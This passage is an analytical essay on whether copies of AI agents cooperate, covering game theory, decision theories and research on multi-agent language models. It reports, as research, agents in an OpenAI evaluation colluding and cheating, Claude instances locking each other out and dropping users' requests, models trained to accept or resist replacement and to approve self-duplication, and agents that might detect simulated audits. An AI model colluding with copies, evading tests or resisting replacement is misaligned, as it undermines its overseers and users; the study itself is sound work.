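Even a slight difference in aims can be enough to undermine cooperation. In one example, two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer gives a version with qualities up to 100 and a bonus of 22, in which the payoffs fall from 111 each to 11 each. With more quality levels, the bonus can be an arbitrarily small part of the payoff.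 Conitzer also asks whether people avoid some of these bad outcomes only because they don't think that far ahead, and whether designers should give AI agents the same limitation.

The designer can change the game. A contract could oblige a run that keeps its hour while the other gives its hour away to give the other compensation worth two bugs. The lone defector would then end up with 1 and the lone cooperator with 2, so cooperating would be better in both columns. Nau's solution uses a mediator instead. Each run submits a sealed move and says whether it accepts a proposal that both give their hours away. If both accept, the mediator carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the sealed moves stand. A run can accept the proposal and submit "keep the hour" as its sealed move. If the other does the same, accepting gives it 2 and refusing would give it 1. Mutual cooperation then passes the group test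 of coherence that it failed before.

Agents can also commit themselves in small steps. In Conitzer's example, which uses the same payoffs as the two runs, two players take turns adding a permanent line to their programs that reads "with probability 40%, cooperate". After the first player adds a line, the second can refuse to add one and try to exploit the first. But the first player will then defect the remaining 60% of the time, so the second can expect at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If they keep taking turns, both players' expected payoffs approach 2, and neither can get more than that by stopping at any stage. However, each player must be able to check that the other's line is there, and the runs in the opening case can't see each other.

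An agent's uncertainty about which copy it is can serve the same purpose. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a trading strategy that profits the agent using it, harms the market, and is hard for a regulator to detect on a real exchange. The regulator could put copies of the trading agents into simulated exchanges, where the strategy is easy to spot, and impose real fines for using it. An agent that can't tell whether it is in a simulation may decide the strategy isn't worth the risk. A more capable agent could be harder to restrain this way, since it might learn to tell simulated exchanges from real ones.

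Designers can choose how much the agents' interests conflict. Conitzer gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars running the same software. The manufacturer could have them all pursue one objective for the whole road network, or have each car act for its owner, which might persuade more people to buy one. In the second case, the cars are copies but don't share a goal.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points towards the supporters' best reply, that capable agents may not need a designer. They could merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions (the scores by which they rank outcomes). If both runs in the opening case came to value the total number of bugs fixed, they would give their hours away. But a run that changes its goal while its copy doesn't will get 0 and leave the copy with 3, so agreeing to merge is itself a Prisoner's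 Dilemma unless each can verify the other's change. The reply therefore depends mainly on whether agents can bind themselves and check each other's commitments without outside help. Greater capability could make that easier, but it could also make commitments easier to fake.

The design view and the flat denial lead to different expectations. If rational agents defect against copies, a contract or a mediator changes the outcome only by turning the game into one where cooperation is in each agent's interest, and without such help a stronger agent should defect at least as often as a weaker one. Conitzer and Oesterheld leave room for agents that cooperate with near-copies unaided, but complain that the philosophical literature offers little guidance on how to build them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde gives practical reasons not to wait for such agents. The designer of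 a platform often has no control over the goals of the agents that meet there, and an agent instructed to sacrifice its own payoff may stop doing so after further optimisation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, then repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts can each sustain that outcome among self-interested players. The proof shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but an agent must still recognise it and carry it out. In the first comparison of these mechanisms on language models, contracts and mediation worked best.

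This argument allows that capability can help cooperation, which the flat denial does not. A stronger agent might keep its hour more reliably when nothing binds the other run, but also be quicker to sign and honour a contract when one is offered.

### Five questions that evidence could answer

- **Do copies want the same outcome?** Researchers can give copies of one model separate tasks, scores or employers, and observe whether each gives up something of its own to improve the total.
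- **Does an agent's choice tell it what its copy will choose?** One can measure how often two copies make the same move when their prompts differ, and whether they cooperate more when a match is likelier. Whether they *should* do so is partly a question for decision theory.
- **Can copies recognise each other?** An agent that can't tell its copy from a stranger, or from an impostor, has little use for a policy of cooperating only with copies.
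- **Does the task benefit from similarity?** Copies that easily make the same move may do badly when one of them has to act differently, so experiments need tasks of both sorts.
- **What did training reward?** The cleanest comparison would start from one model, train one version on each agent's own score and another on the group's, and then pair each version with its copy.

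## Whether copies want the same thing

Skalse (2018) argues in *Two agents can have the same source code* that copies may want different outcomes even though they run the same program. Skalse's example is an agent that tries to gain resources. If two copies of it share an environment, each tries to get the resources for itself, so they work towards different outcomes.

Skalse treats a utility function as a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. Robert Miles, replying to Skalse, traces the difference between the copies to words such as "me" and "I" in the code. An instruction like "maximise the resources that I control" doesn't assign a number to any state until one knows who "I" is. When two copies run it, "I" refers to a different agent in each, so one instruction produces two utility functions. A comment on Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?*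 compares this to a file position stored in a computer's memory, because the same number would pick out different data on a computer with different files.

The two runs with spare hours, A and B, can illustrate this. Their moves can lead to four results, and the table shows the score for each result under each goal.

| Bugs fixed in A's and B's software | "Fix bugs in my software", run by A | "Fix bugs in my software", run by B | "Fix as many bugs as possible", run by either |
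|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the self-centred goal, A most wants the result in the top row and B the one in the bottom row. With the shared goal, both most want two bugs fixed in each. Researchers could search a hand-written program for the pronoun, but a language model has no such line of code, so they have to infer from its choices which kind of goal it has.

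### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai asks in the post how anyone comes to care more about themselves than about others, given that nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent. The post is about human values, but the three designs have quite different consequences for copies.

An agent can be designed to care only about what it perceives, such as the reward it receives. Two copies of this agent with separate inputs want different things from the start. A selfish agent can instead have a fixed goal about the world that contains a detailed description of itself, written when it was made. If someone later copies this agent, the copy inherits the description. Both then share the goal of looking after whoever fits the description, whether that is the original alone or both of them.

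In the remaining design, the agent's goal narrows as it learns. It starts by caring about everyone, and with each observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Exact copies would keep caring about each other, but the two runs in the opening case would stop as soon as they had read their different repair jobs.

Agents whose goals depend on perception or narrow over time would want to change those goals if they could, like the agent described earlier that prefers a joint goal before copying. Dai suggests that an agent with a narrowing goal would freeze its current values. A person who noticed the same tendency might see it as a mistake and go back to earlier values, and Dai doesn't say which response is right. Someone who went all the way back, to before their first observation, would no longer be selfish.

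If the two runs freeze their goals after reading their prompts, their interests will be permanently opposed, but if they return to the goals they had before, their interests will be shared. Greater skill at rewriting goals would help with either change, so it does not settle which one a more capable agent would make.

### The same copies, different decisions

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They express their preference in the same words but want different things. Armstrong then works out how identical copies should decide, depending on how much they care about each other.

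One of Armstrong's cases is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what someone should believe when they can't tell which of several situations they are in. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one agent if it lands heads, or two identical agents in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agents can't tell how many of them there are, but they know any copies will decide as they do.

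Suppose the price is *x* pounds. Agents that care about the total welfare of all copies lose *x* after heads and gain 2(1 − *x*) after tails, because both copies win. Their expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or 1 − 3*x*/2, so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. Agents devoted to a single cause outside themselves reach the same answer, because both copies' winnings go to the cause. Agents that care about the copies' average welfare count the gain after tails only once. Their expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or ½ − *x*, so they should pay no more than 50p.

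Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong names the two possible agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and lets the machine create either of them after heads. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she is indifferent to what happens in a world where the machine made Snow White instead. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one exists, she counts that one as herself. With the coupon at 60p, the results in pence are as follows.

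| What the agent cares about | After heads | After tails | Expected gain | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of the copies | −60 | 80 | 10 | 66.7 |
| Average welfare of the copies | −60 | 40 | −10 | 50 |
| Itself, physically | −60 if it exists, 0 if not | 40 | 5 | 66.7 |
| Itself, psychologically | −60 | 40 | −10 | 50 |

The table shows that at 60p some of these copies buy the coupon and others don't, although they all face the same coin, coupon and evidence. Copies that care about each other's total welfare buy it, but so do physically selfish copies, which care nothing for each other. So an observer who saw two copies make the same choice and both profit could not conclude that they shared a goal.

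A better test has one copy give something up for the other's gain. Armstrong mentions a Beauty who wakes on Monday and could give up a chocolate so that the copy who wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, could have three. A copy that cares about the total gives up the chocolate, but neither sort of selfishness gives Monday's copy a reason to. The spare hours work the same way. Telling a run that its copy has already given its hour away makes the test stricter. A run with the shared goal will still give up its own hour, but one that was relying on its choice as evidence of what the copy would choose no longer has a reason to.

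Selfish copies can still cooperate under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which keeps the agents' goals the same but changes how they reason about each other. The theory uses what Armstrong calls a linking, a restriction on which combinations of choices the agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Suppose both runs believe they will choose alike. Each compares 2 bugs with 1 and cooperates, so they do choose alike. If they believed they would choose differently, each would compare 3 bugs with 0 and defect, making the belief false.

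An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then picks the best option given that linking. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow the theory can make certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. It is also incomplete for agents that are not identical, because it needs an agreed way to divide the benefit, and they may disagree about who should get most of it. Causal decision theorists would point out that the belief that two copies decide independently can also confirm itself, because both then defect. Two selfish copies therefore still need a reason to adopt one linking over the other.

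Armstrong suspects that selfishness is unstable, because agents that can change their own definition of it will have a reason to do so. If so, capable agents may not stay selfish in the way their designers intended, but they wouldn't necessarily come to care about their copies.

### One model, many users

A language model's goal in a given job comes partly from its instructions. Copies that serve different users can therefore compete, like those running the two charitable funds, even if the model has no selfish tendencies.

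Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case. Three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours, instances of every model tested came into conflict, and they quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose.

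Whether the copies made peace depended on the model. In 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, all three instances agreed to a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often shut the other instances out before making peace, though, and Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated. In several runs, the Mythos 5 instances settled the dispute with a contest between the languages, and they ended up with a common goal because the two losers gave up what their users had asked for. The experiment had no groups of different models, so it can't show whether being copies made a truce any easier.

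Paliskara and colleagues studied a milder conflict, in which users' requests compete for something scarce but leave room for compromise. They compared a single agent that serves all the users, the coordinator, with a team of agents that each serve one user. They tested up to five models in each of four settings, which together contain 77 scenarios.

The first setting is the shared computing budget described earlier. In the second, four developers each want a bug fix included in a software release, but there is too little time to test every fix. The third is a fully booked clinic, where agents can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment and then have to find the displaced patient a new time. The table gives the results for these three settings as percentages of the best possible outcome. In the clinic, the best outcome is that every urgent patient gets an appointment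 in time and every displaced patient gets a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, an agent each | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, an agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip for up to sixteen people. One person has a particular request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others pay less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

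A good deal of these gaps seems to come from differences in information rather than from giving copies different goals. The coordinator has every request in front of it, while each agent in a team starts with only its own user's. In the group bookings, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases. That agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of them, because it often placed the order before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, it honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

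Something similar happened at the clinic. When each patient gave all the urgent details in one call, separate agents running GPT-5.6-terra did almost as well as its coordinator, with 89.6% against 89.9%. When the details arrived over several calls, the separate agents reached 45% and the coordinator 70%. Missing information does not explain all the failures. Among the patients with details spread over several calls whom the Opus 5 teams failed, 80% had an agent who knew all the facts by the end. Firmer instructions about booking urgent patients, acting on what other callers said and finishing the job raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% over the whole clinic setting, well above their coordinator.

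The software releases come closer to testing goals. The coordinator nearly always put the more valuable of two fixes first, but separate agents did so less than half the time. When the researchers told separate Opus 5 agents the release manager's priorities, the teams did better than the coordinator. These agents still had different users, so their loyalty to those users cannot have been very strong. In the group bookings, by contrast, at least one assistant changed the order against another user's request in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, though Paliskara and colleagues do not claim that this caused the poor results.

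On the whole, the copies in these experiments seem to have lacked a common ranking and a reliable way to communicate more than they lacked goodwill. Testing how much their goals matter would require keeping the agents separate, giving them all the same information, and varying only whether each serves its own user or the whole group.

### What a model counts as itself

If a model's goal refers to "me" and the model counts its copy as "me", it might treat a gain for the copy as its own. But it is unclear what "me" means for a language model. According to the forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues found in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that models can identify with their weights (the numbers that training sets), a single running instance, a persona or a whole model family. Merely talking about an unrelated subject with a user who holds a particular theory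 of AI identity can change what a model identifies with. This identification also affects behaviour, including decisions that matter for safety. Two copies could therefore start with the same idea of themselves and end up with different ones after separate conversations.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tried to set directly what a model means by "I". They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions. The dialogues stated what the model is and when it would cease to exist, and the researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They then asked each model whether another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences was the same self. They also asked whether the model would agree to be shut down and replaced by that deployment, or by an unrelated system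 that could do the job equally well. The table shows the percentage of yes answers, averaged over the five models.

| What the model learned that "I" means | The identical copy is me | Accept replacement by the copy | Accept replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
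| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| This running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Without the added training, the models almost never regarded an identical copy as themselves, and they were slightly more willing to hand over to a stranger than to a copy. Training them on a few facts about what "I" refers to reversed this. The models that identified with something a copy could share also became more likely to approve a proposal to duplicate themselves, doing so in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 15% before, even though duplication would not have improved the work.

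In every scenario, the copy had the same goal as the model, which makes these answers weaker evidence about cooperation. The definitions disagree about copies with different goals. Under the definition based on weights, a copy that works for a rival company is still "me". Under the one based on goals, that copy is somebody else, while an entirely different model with the same goal would be "me". Hao and Ho also measured what the models chose from a list in imagined situations, not what they would do with a real task at stake. A model that doesn't mind being replaced by its copy might still keep its spare hour while both are running.

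### Helping without being asked

In a 2026 security evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated with each other. OpenAI later presented extracts from their reasoning, and commentators have offered several explanations for why the agents helped one another.

One is that they came to see themselves as parts of a group. Some called the group a "swarm", and *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the idea may have spread from agent to agent, since models pick up a sense of identity from how others address them. An agent that thought of itself this way might put the group's interests first. But the extracts also contain more neutral terms, such as "peers" and "other agents", and thousands of agents took part, so they may not all have thought alike.

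A commenter on the post considers an exchange of favours more likely. Training rewards an agent for completing its own task, so it might help others in the hope that they would help it in return. On this account, the agents' goals stayed self-centred throughout. This fits quite well with one extract, in which the agent notes that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but considers that the group might find a solution everyone could use.

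They may also have been imitating each other. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents justified carrying on by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. Anderson thinks most of those who joined were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the example of others may have given them an excuse more than a motive. OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to training in which agents assist a coordinating agent, which may have taught them to defer to other agents in general.

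These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different behaviour. An agent that trades favours should lose interest in a peer that can't return them, whereas one that identifies with the group should not. An agent that imitates its peers should copy a refusal as readily as an offer of help. An agent that has learned to defer should also take orders from a different model, so its behaviour would be little evidence of how agents treat copies in particular. Even agents that identify with the group need not care that they run the same model, because different models could also form a "swarm".

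The published extracts are too few to show whether the agents shared a goal or were trading favours. They don't show how common talk of a swarm was, whether it increased over time, or whether the agents that talked this way were the ones that put their own tasks aside. Anderson points out that the public evidence also doesn't make clear how much safety training these agents had received. Outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour more closely over a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Settling the question would require complete records of cases in which an agent helped a peer even though doing so set back its own task and it had no prospect of getting anything in return.

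## Whether an agent's own choice tells it what its copy will choose

If both runs have self-centred goals, they are in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither will give its hour away for the other's sake. But each knows it is facing a copy. A run that finds itself deciding to cooperate has learned how one instance of the model reasons about this choice, and the other may well reason the same way. Decision theorists disagree about whether the run should take this into account when it chooses.

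### Three ways to use the same payoff table

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats anything its act does not cause as fixed, including its copy's move. Defecting is better by one bug whichever move the copy makes, so the agent defects, even if it is sure that the copy will make the same choice.

The best argument for causal decision theory (CDT) is that the agent has no control over its copy's choice. A friend who could see what the copy was doing would advise the agent to defect, whichever move the friend saw. The best objection is that pairs of causal reasoners do worse than pairs that cooperate, and can predict this. A causal reasoner can reply that cooperators do better only because their opponents cooperate, and that it would itself get 3 against such an opponent. That is true, but it never faces such an opponent when playing its exact copy, because the copy defects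 too.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the run chooses the act that would be the best news. Its own cooperation would show that its exact copy had cooperated too, which is better news than mutual defection, so it cooperates. The best reason for EDT is that it uses all the run's information about how the two moves are correlated.

The best objection is that an action isn't always worth taking just because it would be good news. Kundu and colleagues reproduce a test question about a gene that causes heart attacks and also makes people wake up late. Getting up early would be good news about one's genes, so EDT seems to recommend setting an alarm, even though an alarm can't change them. Defenders of EDT usually answer that a person who feels like staying in bed already has evidence of the gene, and that getting up adds no further evidence. This answer creates a problem for cooperation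 between copies, because a run that knew all its own inclinations would also know its copy's, and its choice would then tell it nothing more. To keep the argument for cooperation, defenders must add that the run can't know the result of its reasoning before it has finished.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An agent facing an exact copy therefore compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. The best reason for FDT is that it treats copies and genes differently. A copy runs the agent's decision procedure and a gene does not, so an agent that follows FDT cooperates with its copy but stays in bed in the gene case.

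*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the best objection, which is that FDT relies on a notion with no settled mathematical definition. The procedure is a fixed program that will return one particular answer, but a follower of FDT has to work out what would happen if it returned another. This is like asking what else would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 40. It is also unclear when two runs with different prompts count as runs of the same procedure.

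| The other player, or the situation | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A different program whose moves go with one's own | Defect | Cooperate if the link is strong enough | Defect, unless the two share the relevant reasoning |
| A gene behind both late rising and heart attacks | Stay in bed | Get up early, unless one's inclinations already reveal the gene | Stay in bed |

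Kundu and colleagues describe the dispute between CDT and EDT another way, by treating two exact copies as a single player who makes the same decision twice and doesn't remember the first time. When this player considers changing its choice, it imagines the change on both occasions under EDT, but only on the present one under CDT.

### How alike is alike enough

An exact copy is certain to make the same move, but the two runs in the opening case have different prompts, so a match is only probable. An agent that follows EDT then needs to know how probable. Suppose the copy matches the run's move with probability *p*, whichever move the run makes. If the run cooperates, it gets 2 when the moves match and 0 when they don't, so its expected payoff is 2*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 3 when they don't, so its expected payoff is *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better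 when 2*p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* must be above 3/4.

Now suppose that the copy mirrors the run with probability *X* and otherwise defects. Cooperating is worth 2*X*, while defecting is worth 1, because the copy then defects whether or not it is mirroring. Cooperating is now better when *X* is above 1/2. Whether a run should cooperate when it is told that its copy is "60% similar" therefore depends on what the phrase means.

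| Meaning of "60% similar" | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same move 60% of the time and the opposite move otherwise | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Mirrors 60% of the time and otherwise defects | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mirrors 60% of the time and otherwise cooperates | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Mirrors 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In the top row, a copy that doesn't match the run still reacts to it by doing the opposite, so a defector gets 3 bugs out of every mismatch. In the other rows, a copy that isn't mirroring the run does what it would have done anyway, and cooperating comes out 0.2 ahead whichever choice that is.

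A single rule covers all these cases. Let *a* be the probability that the copy cooperates if the run does, and *d* the probability that it cooperates if the run defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a* and defecting is worth 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*, so the run should cooperate if *a* − *d* is more than 1/2. For a copy that matches with probability *p*, *a* − *d* is 2*p* − 1, and for a copy that mirrors with probability *X*, it is *X*. A match rate of 3/4 is therefore as strong a link as a mirroring rate of 1/2. The match rate is higher because two runs that each toss a coin match half the time with no link between them.

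The rule also shows why a record of past agreement can mislead. Suppose two runs each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same move in 82% of games, above the threshold of 3/4. But the copy cooperates 90% of the time whatever the run does, so *a* − *d* is zero and the run gains nothing by cooperating. Whether the run gains depends on how the copy's behaviour varies with its own, and the run never observes what the copy would have done if the run had chosen differently.

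Kundu and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they told language models only that they were some percentage "similar" to their opponent. The models variously took this to mean a general likeness, a correlation between answers, or the chance that both drew their answers from the same distribution.

The threshold also depends on how much a cooperator helps the other run. If an hour could fix five bugs in the other run's software instead of two, and still only one in its own, cooperating would be the better choice whenever *a* − *d* was above 1/5. With ten bugs, 1/10 would be enough. Two copies whose choices are fairly weakly linked could therefore still have reason to do each other large favours that require giving up little. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

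### Similarity equilibrium

The calculations so far concern one run with a fixed estimate of what its copy will choose. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues proposed an equilibrium concept for similar players in games where everyone has the same options and payoffs. Suppose that everyone is playing some strategy *s*, and one player considers switching to another. That player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay with *s*. If no player expects to gain by switching under this assumption, *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium. The definition allows a different *b* for each pair of players, but a single value is enough to illustrate it.

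When *b* is 0, a player that switches strategy expects to switch alone. Nash equilibrium rests on the same assumption, so the two concepts give the same symmetric outcomes. When *b* is 1, the player expects everyone to switch with it, so an equilibrium must be the best outcome the players can reach by all using the same strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is mutual cooperation.

The economist John Roemer proposed a closely related test, Kantian equilibrium, in 2010. Roemer's players ask whether they would like everyone to change their actions in the same way, for example by contributing 10% more. In a symmetric game where everyone acts alike, this amounts to asking which common action would be best, as in a similarity equilibrium with *b* at 1. But a Kantian player asks this because it thinks people should cooperate this way, while a player with *b* at 1 asks because it expects the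 others to do what it does. The player with *b* at 1 would have no reason to keep cooperating if it found out that the others would not do the same.

For values of *b* in between, stability depends on whether a run would gain by switching. If both runs are defecting, switching to cooperation changes a run's expected payoff from 1 to 2*b*, so mutual defection is stable up to *b* = 1/2. If both are cooperating, switching to defection changes it from 2 to 3(1 − *b*) + *b* = 3 − 2*b*, so mutual cooperation is stable from *b* = 1/2 upwards. The threshold is the same as for a mirroring copy, because a copy that doesn't follow the switch carries on as before.

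Some games have no equilibrium for certain values of *b*. In one of Kundu and colleagues' examples, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2. When both charge 2, a seller that switches to 5 expects 5*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is above 0.4. When both charge 5, a seller that drops to 4 expects 6 − 2*b*, which is more than 5 if *b* is below 0.5. If *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5, sellers at 2 therefore want to switch to 5, sellers at 5 want to undercut each other, and neither 3 nor 4 is stable either. Moderately similar copies may thus have no equilibrium, even if they agree exactly on how similar they are.

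Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much players can lose by being imperfect copies. Let *n* be the number of players, and *R* the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any *b*-similarity equilibrium, a player gets at most *R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1)) less than it would if everyone used the best common strategy. They prove this by considering a player who switches to that strategy. With probability *b*^(*n*−1), all the others follow and the player gets the best common payoff. Otherwise, it gets at most *R* less than that. The player's equilibrium payoff must be at least its expected payoff from switching, or it would switch.

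With five players, *b* = 0.9 and a payoff range of 3, the chance that all four others follow is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the limit is 3 × (1 − 0.6561), or about 1.03. The limit rises from 0.3 with two players to about 2.4, most of the payoff range, with sixteen. A similarity of 90% between each pair therefore guarantees little in a large group.

The loss can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose each of five players has one unit to keep or put into a common pot, and every unit in the pot becomes 3⅓ units, shared equally among all five. The payoffs range from ⅔ for a lone contributor to 3⅔ for someone who keeps their unit while the others contribute, so *R* is again 3. A player that switches from keeping to contributing gives up 1 unit and expects to gain ⅔ × (1 + 4*b*), counting its own contribution and those of the players who follow. Switching is worthwhile if *b* is above 1/8. When *b*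 is 0.9, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute, and nothing is lost.

None of this gives an agent that follows CDT a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues say that their concept requires some acceptance of EDT-style reasoning, and that a CDT agent that sees similarity as mere correlation will defect at any value of *b*. They propose the concept mainly as a description of how language models decide.

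In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the players choose rules for responding to a number that measures how different their rules are. A causal reasoner can accept this use of similarity because a player that adopts a more selfish rule changes the number its opponent sees, which can cause the opponent to defect. The two runs with spare hours do not see such a number.

### Predicting a copy by predicting oneself

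To estimate *b* or *X*, a run can use its self-model, which is its representation of how it decides. It works out what it would do in the copy's place and predicts that the copy will do the same. People predict strangers in a similar way, but a copy has the same decision process as the run, so the prediction should be much more accurate.

The difficulty is that the run is trying to predict a choice it hasn't made yet. If it already knows that it will defect, it has nothing left to decide. The probability that EDT uses, that the copy cooperates if the run does, is also undefined in that case. It is the probability that both cooperate divided by the probability that the run cooperates, and both are zero when the run is certain it will defect.

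Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent must give every available action some probability, however small. Suppose a run is 99% sure that it and its copy will both defect and 1% sure that they will both cooperate. Under these beliefs, the copy is certain to cooperate if the run cooperates and to defect if the run defects, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. The run therefore cooperates, although it had thought this very unlikely. Its self-model was wrong and needs correcting, but its choice depended only on what it expected its copy to do given each action, not on how likely it thought each action was.

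A language model may settle on cooperating with a probability of 70% and then draw its answer at random. Another run of the model may settle on the same 70% but make its own draw. Once a run knows the 70%, the result of its draw gives it no further evidence about the copy's. The reasoning that led to the 70% is still evidence, because the two runs' reasoning is linked, though each run's answer is only a noisy sign of that reasoning.

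Differences in input weaken the link further. In the opening case, each run knows its own repair job but not the other's. One may be close to finishing and the other stuck, or one prompt may stress a deadline. To predict its copy's choice, a run has to imagine how it would respond to a prompt it hasn't seen. Suppose each difference between the prompts has a 10% chance of making the copy decide on other grounds. With six differences, the copy still mirrors the run with a probability of about 53%, and cooperating is just worthwhile. With seven, the probability falls to about 48%, and cooperating is no longer worthwhile.

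Many differences between the copies' prompts won't matter. For example, a deadline may change how a run fixes a bug without changing what it does with a spare hour. But a run can't assume this, because its reason for keeping the hour may come from something in its own prompt. In that case, its choice is poor evidence of what a copy with a different prompt will choose.

### An agent that is part of its own world

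Meulemans and colleagues build a general theory of agents that predict themselves. In the standard theory of learning agents, an agent has beliefs about its surroundings but not about its own behaviour. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes both the agent's way of acting and its surroundings. When such an agent considers an action, it rules out the universes in which it would have acted differently. If most of the remaining ones contain a copy that acts the same way, the action is evidence of what the copy will do, even though neither player's move causes the other's in any of them.

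In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so neither can reward or punish the other. They don't know that they are copies, but each starts by assigning some probability to it and otherwise assumes that the other is a stranger with a randomly drawn strategy. Because they are identical, they make the same move in every round, which gradually convinces them that they are copies. They defect until this probability passes 1/2 and cooperate from then on, which is again the threshold for a mirroring copy.

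To see how long this takes, suppose each agent starts out 10% sure that the other is a copy. Suppose also that 5% of strangers would keep defecting for as long as the other player did, and that half of the others still defecting would stop in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that a stranger would have defected throughout | Belief that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
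| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 53% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 29% | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 17% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 11% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

The result depends heavily on how sure the agents are at the start that they are copies. With these strangers, two agents that start out less than about 4.8% sure will defect for ever, because a stranger who always defects looks just like a copy that does. If 90% of strangers would always defect, the agents would have to start out more than 47% sure to avoid this, because shared defection is weak evidence of being copies when nearly everyone defects.

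Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should start with a strong belief that they are dealing with copies of themselves, because simpler hypotheses deserve more weight and two identical agents take only about half as long to describe as two different ones. This is reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about the other agents around it, but a deployed model usually knows a good deal about them, and that knowledge may count for more than simplicity.

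A conventional agent can also cooperate, but for a bad reason. In another version of the example, an agent has no beliefs about itself but thinks its surroundings might copy whatever it does. It ends up cooperating because it believes that its move causes the other player's. Observers who see two copies cooperate therefore can't tell whether the copies reasoned evidentially or were mistaken about cause and effect.

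The framework doesn't guarantee cooperation either. An agent that always defects never finds out what would have happened if it had cooperated, so it can go on believing that cooperating would be a sign of living in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what the rewards are, any fixed pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Experimenting would help, but it can be dangerous.

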